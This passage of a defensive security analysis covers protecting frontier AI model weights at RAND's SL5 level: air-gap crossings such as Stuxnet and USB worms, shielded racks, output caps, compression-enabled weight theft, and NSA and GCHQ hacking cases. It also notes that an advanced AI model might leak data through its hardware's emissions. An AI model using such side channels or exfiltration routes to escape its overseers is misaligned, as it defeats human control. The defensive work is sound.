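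Full inspection is realistic for a few critical parts. A site might have 10,000 accelerators but only a few dozen encryption devices and boundary devices that enforce the output cap. Inspectors can X-ray all of those and compare each with a trusted reference, which removes the sampling problem. They may still fail to recognise a well-made implant, and an alteration inside a chip is harder to see than an added component. The boundary devices are a good place to concentrate the effort because the cap is useless if they are compromised.

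The remaining accelerators are too numerous to examine as closely, so the design has to tolerate an altered one. The output cap helps because an altered accelerator inside an enclave would still have to send the weights out through the capped connection. The Task Force intends the cap to hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. The cap protects against bulk copying, but not against sabotage or the loss of small secrets such as keys.

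If a company applied all of these measures, they would plausibly stop the kind of interdiction the NSA described in 2010. They would help much less against an agency working through a willing or compromised chip maker, because escorts would be guarding hardware that was already altered and inspectors would be comparing it with an altered reference. Against that attacker, an SL5 site would depend mainly on its isolation and its output cap.

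## Crossing air gaps

An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, but people still bring data, software and spare parts in and take results out. Western intelligence agencies have used such deliveries to get into isolated networks. In most known cases they only needed to carry in a program or bring out a modest amount of information, whereas someone stealing a frontier model's weights would have to get terabytes out.

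### Stuxnet and the engineer at Natanz

The best-known malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection (The Times of Israel, *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*), so someone had to bring the malware in.

In *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company. He supplied information that Stuxnet's developers needed and later helped deliver the malware. RAND, which drew on the same account, noted that the planners set up several front companies to get this one man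 inside. It also counted at least four zero-days in the operation.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) summarises its findings that the man was Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai, and that he installed equipment containing the malware in 2007. The Dutch government reportedly did not know what he had done. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the malware very probably came in with a water pump rather than on a USB stick, and van Sabben probably did not know the details. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* notes that the exact method and how much he knew remain unclear.

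Both versions depend on anonymous sources. They disagree about who the man was and what he carried, but agree that he had a plausible reason to be there. A ban on USB sticks would stop the attack described in the first version but not the one in the second. AI data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, and national security experts told RAND that low-tech building systems have many vulnerabilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question.

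Stuxnet is probably the clearest public example of what attackers in a top-priority operation will do to cross an air gap. If the "billion-dollar" in OODA Loop's headline is about right, its cost reached RAND's budget ceiling for an OC5 operation. But Stuxnet was sabotage, so the planners did not need to get a large file out once the malware was in place.

### Tools that travelled on USB sticks

The Equation Group had a worm for moving information across air gaps in both directions. Kaspersky called it Fanny and dated it to 2008. The worm copied itself from one computer to another on USB sticks, and it used two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet.

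Kaspersky concluded that Fanny's main purpose was to map isolated networks. A USB stick that had been plugged into an isolated computer brought back a description of that computer, and the operators could send commands to it the same way. The exchange was slow and relied on staff carrying sticks back and forth, but the operators never had to enter the building. This is grade three evidence.

The CIA also built tools for crossing air gaps. WikiLeaks' first Vault 7 press release, in March 2017, mentioned Hammer Drill, which infected software distributed on CDs and DVDs. In June 2017 WikiLeaks published manuals for Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools for reaching closed Windows networks through USB sticks. According to the manuals, which are grade one evidence, several infected computers on a closed network could share tasks and data.

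Other states also cross air gaps. RAND cited the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. All were suspected of links to states. Many went undetected for years. Almost half used a software flaw to start automatically when someone plugged in the device, and almost half let the operators send commands as well as collect data.

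The United States has also been a victim. In 2008, malware called Agent.btz infected the Department of Defense, and RAND traced it to a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The department created US Cyber Command as part of its response. The infection happened despite the department's strict rules, which is a reason to prefer machines without usable ports over rules about using ports.

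### Radios hidden in equipment

An agency that can place hardware inside the building can use radio instead of waiting for a USB stick to come back. The ANT catalogue offered a family of implants called COTTONMOUTH, which hid a radio in USB hardware. One model looked like an ordinary USB plug and cost about $20,000 per unit in lots of 50. The catalogue advertised that it could bridge an air gap, letting operators communicate by radio with software on the isolated computer.

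The New York Times reported in January 2014, drawing on NSA documents, computer experts and US officials, that the NSA had used radio implants since at least 2008. The implants could transmit to a relay station miles away, but in most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to put the hardware in place. The newspaper also reported that the NSA had put software on nearly 100,000 computers around the world. The agency installed most of this software over ordinary networks, and the number of radio implants is unknown.

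The catalogue alone is grade one evidence, but the officials' statements that the agency used the technology make the evidence somewhat stronger. The reporting gives no data rate for stealing a large file. A radio fast enough to send commands, documents or passwords might still be far too slow for terabytes of weights.

### Keeping the gap closed

RAND's design for an isolated SL5 network reduces the ways in. At SL4 a developer removes cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules from the machines that hold the weights, and removes USB ports or fills them with epoxy. At SL5 the developer must physically remove or disable the remaining communication hardware, because an intruder could reverse a software setting. Staff do almost all their work with the network in person. The Task Force similarly bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones and wants all equipment hardwired.

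These measures would have made Fanny's route much harder, since a machine without a working port cannot read a USB stick. But a site must still load new data through a staging area, which needs the closest attention. The Task Force's draft requires human review only of data that the automated screening quarantines, and it lets a company review just a sample of that data. A zero-day hidden in an ordinary file might never reach a reviewer, because nothing about the file would trigger the screening.

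Data approved to go out must be encrypted and carried on storage devices that are easy to destroy and hold no more than 1% of the full weights. RAND suggested optical discs. A disc that never returns would also prevent the two-way exchange that Fanny relied on. The CIA's Hammer Drill shows that incoming discs need to be treated with as much suspicion as USB sticks.

Staff may be tempted to break these rules in an emergency. RAND warned that an attacker could deliberately disrupt a critical service so that someone would connect outside equipment to repair it. SL5 therefore puts security ahead of availability and forbids connecting any external device to the isolated network, even if the system is down. This rule is expensive for a company in the middle of a training run, so the security team needs the authority to enforce it.

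The company also has to check that the network is still isolated. RAND requires automated leak tests from SL4 up, and it also calls for a team that looks by hand for other ways out of the network. Many US classified networks already use automated tests of this kind. One expert told RAND that these networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

The figure comes from a single expert, and RAND did not make clear whether it applies to each network or to all of them combined. An unintended event also does not mean that anyone stole data. Still, if each network had 300 a year, that would be nearly six a week, on systems run by organisations with decades of practice. An AI company new to this work should expect its network to connect to the outside by mistake, and RAND noted that a capable attacker can exploit such connections.

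Frequent testing shortens these lapses, but the Task Force lets each company decide how often to test. The automated test finds accidental routes to the internet but does not detect a private radio or a USB stick in someone's pocket.

An air gap therefore works well against remote attackers and slows the extraction of stolen data. It is much less reliable at keeping out malware from OC5 attackers. The agencies in the recorded cases were willing to recruit an insider, set up front companies or wait months for someone to carry a USB stick across the gap, and an SL5 site would justify that effort.

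### Shielded rooms and racks

Removing radios from the approved equipment does not protect against a radio that someone has hidden in it, on site or in transit. It also does not stop ordinary components from giving off signals. RAND cited research in which malware turned a computer's internal speakers, drive cables and memory wiring into transmitters. The Task Force added that an advanced AI model might learn to communicate through its hardware's emissions.

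The draft requires two layers of shielding. The first surrounds the room and blocks radio signals. Dedicated equipment also smooths the power supply so that nobody can learn about the computing from changes on the power line. Walls must muffle sound, and the rules prohibit windows unless safety codes require them. The second layer is a shielded rack around each system in a Weight Enclave that processes protected models. The racks must meet an NSA specification of 100 decibels (dB) of attenuation for frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

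Every 10 dB of shielding reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth of it. In open air, power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver would have to be about 100,000 times closer to pick up the same signal through the shield. An implant's radio that normally carried ten kilometres would carry about ten centimetres.

Real racks will probably do worse than this, because they need doors and openings for power, cooling and data. A door left open during maintenance removes most of the benefit. The Task Force has not decided whether every rack needs the full 100 dB or a weaker specification would be enough.

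Imperfect shielding can protect something as large as a model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating slow leaks makes the defences much cheaper. In its example, moving the raw weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second takes over three years. A copy compressed to a tenth of the size would take about four months, so the argument depends on an accurate estimate of the model's size.

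A properly built and closed shielded rack would very probably work against the radio implants in the ANT catalogue. It should reduce a signal designed to travel miles to one that barely leaves the cabinet. It does not protect against removable media or an implant that uses the site's own cables.

### What an output cap limits

An output cap is designed for an intruder who is already inside, so it works the same way whether the malware arrived on a USB stick, in a pump or with a bribed employee. The device that enforces the cap can be very simple, which makes it easier to verify than a whole data centre.

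Greenblatt (2024) argues in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that limiting how much data can leave the servers could keep attackers from uploading a model's weights, even if they fully controlled those servers. Weights are very large, while most secrets that spies want, such as emails or source code, are small enough to get out under the same limit.

RAND includes limits on outgoing data at three security levels. At SL3, a cap is one of several ways to let researchers run their own code on the weights, and RAND suggested keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size a year. At SL4, hardware must limit every continuous connection, for example with low-capacity cables, and RAND suggested limiting total output to 5 percent a year. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any means, except for weights inside special tamper-resistant devices.

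For a model of one terabyte (TB), the SL4 limit of 5 percent is 50 GB a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years. The SL5 limit is 600 GB a year, 12 times as much, so the same file could leave in 20 months. The higher level has the looser limit because data flows out automatically at SL4, while each transfer at SL5 needs approval and should be rare.

Much of the protection at SL5 therefore comes from the reviewers. However, they could not read the full 50 GB that RAND allows, since that much plain text is roughly eight billion words. A company that wants meaningful human review will have to release far less.

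Exceptions can also undermine a cap. RAND's example for SL3 gives approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher using the full quota would take out 12 GB a year, more than 1 percent of a 1 TB model, and fifty would take out 600 GB. RAND meant these figures as illustrations, but a company that adopted them together would have a much weaker cap than it thought.

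In the Task Force's design, data that passes a Weight Enclave's cap is still inside the isolated SL5 Network, so a thief would have to cross a second boundary. But the encrypted media that carry whole models between enclaves bypass the cap. Their security depends on physical custody and on the rule that at least two people must authorise any operation on the weights.

### Compressed weights and the safety margin

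RAND advised companies to assume that an attacker would take only four bits of each weight, rather than the 16 commonly stored, because models still perform reasonably well at that precision. Part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommended treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, and preferably smaller still.

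Later work supports the caution. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A thief can compress weights further than usual because the compressed model doesn't have to run quickly, and a slow, expensive recovery afterwards is acceptable. Their clearest result, a 16-fold reduction, is for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The higher figures depend more on extrapolation, although the larger models they examined seemed easier to compress.

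The table shows how long a 1 TB model would take to leave if an attacker used the entire allowance and nobody noticed.

| Size the thief needs | At SL4's 50 GB a year | At SL5's 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 20 years | 20 months |
| 250 GB, four bits per weight instead of 16 | 5 years | 5 months |
| 100 GB, RAND's minimum discount | 2 years | 2 months |
| 62.5 GB, 16 times smaller | 15 months | About 5 weeks |
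| 10 GB, 100 times smaller | About 10 weeks | About 6 days |

A shorter transfer also gives defenders less time to notice. Brown and colleagues modelled this with a fixed chance of detection each day. At 1 percent a day, a thief using the full SL5 allowance would have about a 0.2 percent chance of going unnoticed for 20 months. The chance would be 54 percent for two months and 94 percent for six days. The real daily chance of detection is unknown, but many of the frameworks in ESET's count ran for years before anyone found them, so a company should not assume it is high.

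The remedy is to calculate the cap from the model's compressed size. Under RAND's minimum discount, a 5 percent annual cap on a 1 TB model falls from 50 GB to 5 GB, which restores the 20-year margin. RAND set the SL5 allowance at a fixed 50 GB a month, so it doesn't adjust in this way. That amount is 0.5 percent of a 10 TB model, 5 percent of a 1 TB model and 50 percent of a 100 GB model. A company should replace the fixed allowance with a percentage, and recalculate the percentage when compression improves.

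RAND warned that if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities, rate limiting "may cease to be tenable". Brown and colleagues also tested hiding a watermark in the weights to identify stolen copies. They found that it was effective and required few resources, but it can only help to prove where a model came from.

### How much a site needs to send out

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output caps harm legitimate work. The answer depends largely on who uses the model. Brown and colleagues assumed that an average user of a text service receives 10 pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, a cap of 50 GB a year has room for roughly 4,600 such users, and a cap of 5 GB for about 460. Such caps may be enough for a company's own researchers if they read text and leave large files inside the secure network, but they are far too small for a public service with millions of customers.

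The Task Force's cap likewise works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The Task Force therefore suggests moving data-heavy work inside and sending out only final results. For instance, a model's long private reasoning could stay inside while the short answer leaves.

Greenblatt was more hopeful about public services. He reasoned that a company's best model probably doesn't generate many more tokens than it has parameters, because a company with that much demand would do better to spend more on training. Outputs and weights would then be similar in size. This falls short of the Task Force's condition, so he also proposed compressing the outputs, perhaps a hundredfold.

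He estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft other than by physical break-in, and about a 60 percent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because leading models had become smaller, though he noted that users often do not need to receive a model's reasoning.

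Compression of this kind has since improved. The sender and receiver both run a small model that predicts the text, and the sender transmits only what the small model fails to predict. The small model has to be outside the cap, so it should be one whose theft the company could tolerate. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced responses to about 3 percent of their original size by asking the large model for a shorter version and then compressing it. With that reduction, a cap could be about 30 times tighter and still let the same number of answers through.

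In a more radical experiment, a small model attempted a problem and then asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so the large model had to send out only ten bits. On easier tests, the small model corrected 23 to 72 percent of the answers that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. On harder tests, it corrected 7 to 38 percent.

Some of that gain did not come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected 19 percent of such answers on a school mathematics test, compared with 23 percent with the large model's help. On a competition mathematics test, it did better alone. The shorter rewrites are therefore the more dependable result for now. They make caps practical for more sites than RAND's sceptics assumed, but not yet for a mass-market service that also sends images, audio and video.

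For a site that does internal research and keeps bulky data inside, a well-chosen cap is the strongest of these defences against copying weights over a network. An intruder with many zero-days could defeat the monitoring software and still face the cap. However, the cap cannot stop someone from carrying a drive out, and it fails if an attacker has physically altered the device that enforces it.

### Keys and other small secrets

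A cap gives almost no protection to anything small. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, so at 50 GB a year, the SL4 limit for a 1 TB model, it could leave in about a fiftieth of a second. A cap ten times tighter would increase that to only a fifth of a second.

RAND reported that many people consider it infeasible to steal full weights through a side channel, such as emissions, because so little data gets through. But a side channel can still reveal a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that gives access to them. RAND cited an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. The 100 dB racks may therefore matter more for protecting keys than for protecting the weights themselves.

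The Task Force wants each accelerator to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot read. RAND's SL5 measures also rule out any system for recovering lost keys, because it would be another way to obtain them. This means that staff who lose a key also lose the data.

Research ideas are harder to protect in this way because people have to know them to use them. RAND's separate study of these ideas lists 44 ways to steal them. Even with a perfectly set output cap, a company's method for training its next model could leak in a message of a few hundred words.

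## Exploitation at scale and stockpiled vulnerabilities

In most of the intrusions in the leaked record, the agencies broke in over the internet through software flaws, without needing to tamper with a delivery or send a spy with a USB stick. They did this often enough to need a large permanent staff and eventually an automated control system. An isolated site is much harder to reach this way, but its software still has flaws, and its engineers and suppliers still use the internet.

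### Tens of thousands of footholds

The count of 231 US offensive operations in 2011 comes from a secret intelligence budget that Snowden gave to the Washington Post. The newspaper's August 2013 report, which the Daily Herald carried as *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, said nearly three-quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets. Former officials said these included Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. US agencies define an offensive operation as an attempt to manipulate, disrupt or destroy information or the computers that hold it, and they call spying "exploitation". The count therefore probably excludes most thefts of data, so it supports RAND's estimate of OC4 operations less directly than it seems to.

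GENIE, the NSA's project for breaking into foreign computers and keeping control of them, is a better guide to spying. Leaked budget pages from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Computer Network Operations*, show a request of $651.7 million for 2013, with 1,231 civilian staff and 639 military positions. According to the Post, the NSA had implants in 21,252 machines in 2008 and 68,975 in 2011. It planned to have 85,000 to 96,000 by the end of 2013.

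The agency fully used only about one in eight of its implants in 2011. For 2013, it expected fewer than 1 percent to contribute to its intelligence reports. Most of the rest were a reserve. One intelligence official, speaking generally, compared such an implant to a window left unlocked for a later visit. An agency that targeted an AI company might therefore already have a way into one of the company's suppliers or telecoms providers.

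The 2011 counts are grade two evidence, while those for 2013 are only plans. According to the budget pages, the NSA usually got in remotely with tools and infrastructure it already had, and sent people to place hardware only when that failed. It also requested $5.5 million to test implants against commercial security products before using the implants. A company that relies on off-the-shelf antivirus software should assume that such an attacker has already tested its implants against that software.

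The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would be more than half the staff who ran all of GENIE, so even the NSA could have carried out very few such operations at once.

Each human operator could control only so many machines, which limited the scale of the NSA's hacking. The NSA automated the work with TURBINE, a system that could manage "potentially millions of implants". *NSA documents reveal plans to infect “millions” of computers around the world*, OpenMedia's repost of a March 2014 Intercept article by Gallagher and Greenwald, reported that this automation reduced human oversight of the hacking. An extract in Statewatch's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* says that Britain's GCHQ played an important role in developing the malware tactics and that the Menwith Hill base in northern England was an integral part of TURBINE.

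"Millions" was the system's intended capacity, not a count of infected machines. The total matters less to an SL5 site than the fact that a system handling routine targets frees the agency's best hackers to work on difficult ones.

### Reaching a chosen person

Two other systems, QUANTUM and FOXACID, let the NSA pick out one person among millions of internet users. Schneier, who studied the Snowden documents with the Guardian, described them in October 2013. QUANTUM used equipment at key points on the internet backbone, the main links that carry traffic between networks. When a target opened a web page, this equipment could respond before the real site did and direct the browser to a FOXACID server, which tried to infect the computer.

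According to Schneier, FOXACID chose exploits based on the target's value and the risk of discovery, and saved the rarest for the most important targets. Kaspersky saw the Equation Group use its hard drive modules with similar restraint. A company that has only caught ordinary malware therefore has little evidence of how it would fare as a top-priority target.

In an interview with Democracy Now!, Gallagher discussed documents describing how the NSA posed as a Facebook server to infect a target's computer and take files from its hard drive. The NSA denied impersonating American social media sites and denied infecting millions of computers. The first denial contradicts The Intercept's account, but the second is compatible with the documents, which describe a capacity to infect that many.

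Neither system can redirect a browser that has no internet connection, so the SL5 Network should be out of their reach. But the same engineers will have other computers for email and the web, and those are exposed.

### Belgacom

GCHQ used this kind of access against Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, in an operation it called Socialist. The Belgian state owned most of the company, and Belgium is an ally of the United Kingdom. Statewatch's *Belgacom Attack* quotes a GCHQ presentation that gives the aim as "to enable better exploitation of Belgacom". According to the journalist Dell Cameron's summary of The Intercept's reporting, GCHQ wanted to spy on the phones of targets travelling in Europe and break into the data links between Belgacom and its international partners.

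Belgacom was useful because one of its subsidiaries handled calls and emails to and from the Middle East, North Africa and South America. Belgacom's customers included NATO, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) suggests that spying on them may have been another motive.

GCHQ targeted three engineers with access to sensitive parts of the network. It lured them to a fake version of LinkedIn, installed malware on their computers and stole their keys to the secure systems. It then moved deeper in stages, which The Intercept dates to between January and December 2011, though an earlier account by The Intercept (2015) puts the start in 2010.

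GCHQ called the operation "hugely successful". It reached the core of the network and collected encrypted and unencrypted private communications. It also got into the links that carried mobile phone users' web browsing and multimedia messages. Nobody outside GCHQ knows everything it took, because the malware stored stolen data in encrypted containers that Belgian investigators could not fully open. The malware sent this data out during business hours, when it blended with normal traffic.

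Belgacom discovered that GCHQ had hacked its network because of a malfunctioning email server. The company first noticed the fault in summer 2012 and took it for a routine problem. When the fault returned in June 2013, the company's experts found malware disguised as Microsoft software. GCHQ had by then been inside the network for more than two years. In late August the malware began deleting itself and vanished within minutes, but the investigators had already made copies.

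These copies make Belgacom one of the best-documented cases. Investigators found the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride" in the code, and Snowden's documents use those names for a hacking tool that GCHQ and the NSA shared. The evidence is therefore both grade two and grade three. Even so, the Belgian police considered it too circumstantial to prove a case against GCHQ. They traced the servers that received the stolen data to invented customers, one of whom had given a German theatre as an address. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help.

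Belgacom replaced thousands of computers at a cost of several million euros and later committed more than $55 million to better security. People familiar with the investigation told The Intercept they believed parts of the malware had survived the clean-up. The British government has never acknowledged the operation. A Belgian minister speculated in 2016 that his country's intelligence services might have agreed to it, though he admitted he did not have all the information.

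The route through the engineers is the most relevant part for an AI company. GCHQ did not need to defeat the secure systems directly, because the engineers already had access and their computers could also reach LinkedIn. An SL5 site should block this route by keeping work on the weights and web browsing on separate machines and networks. A company at a lower level, whose researchers reach the weights from ordinary laptops, is in much the same position as Belgacom was.

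### Huawei

The NSA's operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, was code-named Shotgiant. It began in 2009, according to ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports*, and by 2010 the agency had broken into the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen.

Sanger and Perlroth reported in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (New York Times, 2014) that the NSA was creating back doors into Huawei's networks while American officials warned that Huawei might do the same to others. The NSA wanted to look for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and to learn how to exploit Huawei's products so that it could get into the networks of foreign customers who bought them. These customers included allies and countries that avoided American equipment. The NSA explained in one document that "many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced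 products."

Huawei routed its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, so the NSA could read much of it, including founder Ren Zhengfei's. The NSA also took information on 1,400 customers and the secret source code of individual products. It complained in an internal document of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it", as quoted in the Inquirer's *US NSA spies on China telcoms giant Huawei* (2014). The Times left out technical details of how the NSA got in.

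An expert quoted by IEEE Spectrum said the NSA would search Huawei's source code for back doors the company had planted and for zero-days the agency could use itself. Attackers can therefore find new flaws in stolen code, and a single theft can help them attack every customer of the product.

This is a serious problem for SL5. An agency is less likely to have stockpiled exploits for the in-house or specially vetted software that RAND wants at that level, but if it steals the source code, it can look for flaws in private. An AI company should therefore protect the source code of its security systems almost as carefully as its weights. It can't rely on an output cap to protect that code.

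### How long a flaw stays secret

RAND cites its own 2017 study of zero-days, in which half of the flaws remained unknown for more than five years to anyone outside the group that had found them. If flaws become known at a steady rate, an agency with a stock of 50 would need about seven new ones a year to replace those it lost. Flaws that an agency finds itself generally last longer than those it buys, since the seller also knows about a purchased flaw.

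EternalBlue fits this pattern. It exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software built into Windows, and the Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to RAND.

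WannaCry came two months after the fix was released, so its victims were mainly those who had not installed it. RAND's seven-day deadline for critical updates would have protected a company in time. Fast updating is necessary against copycats and criminals, but it does not stop an attacker who holds a zero-day, as the NSA did for the five years before the fix.

A flaw can also reach other attackers without the public learning of it. According to RAND, Chinese state hackers have several times obtained flaws that the NSA was using, years before anyone reported them. They had one, EpMe, for at least four years before its discovery. An American AI company therefore cannot assume that only the US can exploit the flaws the NSA holds. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, and each flaw it keeps leaves American companies exposed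 to anyone else who finds or steals it.

### Two zero-days or fifty

An attacker with two zero-days has to choose carefully where to use them. One might get the attacker into a company's network and the other past the first internal barrier, but the next defence may stop the attack. An attacker with 50 can keep going and try another route if one fails.

In a simplified example, a company's security depends on four products from a market of 40, and each of the attacker's flaws is equally likely to be in any of the 40. Two flaws cannot cover all four products, but 50 have about a 26 percent chance of doing so. The real figure for an agency would probably be higher, because it looks for flaws in the products its targets use rather than collecting them at random.

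Fifty zero-days is a realistic number for a state. Google's researchers have caught an average of about 30 a year in use since 2014, and RAND treats that as a lower bound. The 2013 GENIE budget included $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases" of flaws, less than 4 percent of the project's total. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of a possible price for a serious flaw in the Chrome browser. At that price, the $25.1 million alone would have bought 50. Prices in 2013 may have differed, but the NSA also found flaws itself, so purchases were only part of its supply.

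Once an agency has acquired a vulnerability, the main drawback of using it again is the risk that the victim will notice, which could lead to a fix. If the vulnerability cost $2.5 million, the top of the market range that RAND cites, and each use has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the expected loss per use is only $25,000.

If good monitoring gave an SL5 site a 50 percent chance of catching the exploit, the expected loss would rise to $1.25 million per use. In a routine operation, that might persuade an agency to save the flaw for another target. It would not deter an OC5 operation, because the loss is only 0.125 percent of its $1 billion budget ceiling. A defender against OC5 therefore has to plan for the flaw being used successfully.

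### Less code, and only approved code

The most direct defense against unknown flaws is to run less software that could contain them. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who told an audience that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an intruder can send data to or interact with. Dowd's point was that a large attack surface will always contain a flaw, which an attacker can find with enough effort.

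RAND makes this the main theme of SL3, where code that touches the weights must be simple and use as little outside code as possible. At SL4, the remaining critical code must be small enough for people to fully review and test, often by hand. Devices with sensitive access run stripped-down operating systems and only approved applications. The security team also needs people who can find important zero-days.

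This is difficult for AI companies in particular. RAND expected that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. Securing these platforms or building replacements would take a very large effort. RAND also warned that organisations near SL1 or SL2 that build replacements are more likely to introduce new flaws than to remove old ones.

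Code approval guards against an intruder who is already inside and wants to run a program near the weights. From SL3 up, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4 the company must also wait, for example 24 hours, between a proposal and its approval. RAND added the delay because an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. GCHQ controlled the computers of three Belgacom engineers, so it could have satisfied a two-person rule, but a colleague who read the change the next morning might have caught it.

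The signed-code rule for Weight Enclaves in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* should stop any program an intruder brings in. But the intruder may instead exploit a flaw in a program the company has approved. Signing therefore works well only if the approved code is small and carefully reviewed, and a modern training system may be too large to review that carefully.

RAND also recommends the third level of SLSA, a standard for documenting how a supplier built its software. This documentation helps show that the program a company received came from the expected source code. It does not cover the other software the program relies on, and it cannot rule out malicious code in the supplier's own source.

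### Independent layers

Since some flaws will remain, RAND requires several independent security layers. SL3 has two, meant to withstand an attacker who occasionally gets hold of a zero-day. SL4 has four, for attackers with many zero-days, and SL5 has eight, for attackers who can produce new ones quickly. Reviewers must test each layer as though all the others had already failed, and a company must treat the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

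If failures are independent, a company could combine eight mediocre defences into a very strong one. Eight layers that each have a 50 percent chance of failing would all fail with a probability of 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent.

The result depends on the layers failing independently, which is hard to achieve. Suppose all the layers rely on one chip, supplier or administrator, and there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker has compromised it. The chance that all eight fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 10 percent, which is 26 times the 0.4 percent chance for independent layers.

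| Layers | No shared weakness | 1% chance that a shared weakness defeats all | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 10% |

With a 10 percent shared weakness, going from four layers to eight reduces the risk from 16 to 10 percent. Keeping four layers but halving the shared weakness reduces it to about 11 percent. Adding more layers cannot bring the risk below 10 percent unless the shared weakness also shrinks.

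RAND does not list the eight layers, so each company has to decide what counts as a layer. Many of the proposed defences overlap. Attestation, memory isolation, encryption and the check for signed code all depend on the accelerator, so an attacker who had compromised the chip's design could defeat all four, which makes them a single layer against that attacker. The output cap is a better candidate for a separate layer because it runs on different hardware at the boundary. The air gap around the wider network is another candidate, if different people manage it and its equipment comes from a different supplier.

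People are the easiest shared weakness to overlook. Experts told RAND that even systems with many layers may give a few staff emergency "break glass" access to everything, including the encryption keys. Some of these staff work in legal or compliance departments and know little about security. Compromising just one of their accounts can defeat every layer at once. A company should therefore list the chips, suppliers and people each layer depends on, and count two layers as one if they share any of these.

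Few sites are likely to have eight layers that pass this test. Four separate layers would give more protection than eight that share an administrator, and would be a more realistic target for a first SL5 site.

### AI that finds flaws

RAND's estimates date from 2024, when finding a good zero-day still required scarce experts. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model helped to find new flaws in practice.

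Better exploitation shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it, so the seven days that RAND allows for critical updates may become too long. Better discovery helps both sides, because attackers can add to their stocks faster, but vendors can also find and fix the same flaws, which makes every stock lose its value sooner. If the typical life of a secret flaw fell from five years to one, an agency would need about 35 new flaws a year, instead of seven, to maintain a stock of 50.

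An SL5 site could gain more from AI-driven vulnerability discovery than most defenders. A small, stable program has a limited number of flaws, so a company that repeatedly searches it with the best available model may find most of them. The company also has the source code and can start before the software is deployed. In a huge codebase that changes every day, new flaws may appear as fast as defenders can remove old ones. AI-driven discovery therefore strengthens the case for keeping the code near the weights small.

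It also makes the weights a more attractive target. Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview only while nobody else has a copy. An agency that stole such a model could search any software for flaws and stockpile the ones it found.

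## Tapped links and weakened cryptography

An intelligence agency can copy data as it travels between buildings instead of using software flaws to break into a machine. Encryption should make the copies useless, so the NSA and its partners also worked to weaken encryption products and steal keys. An AI company with several data centres has to worry about all three practices, because its sites need to communicate.

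### Private links between data centres

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, in a programme called MUSCULAR. The agencies tapped the links outside the United States, through an unnamed telecoms provider. According to an internal NSA report from January 2013, the programme had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in 30 days. The records included the content of messages and who had sent and received them.

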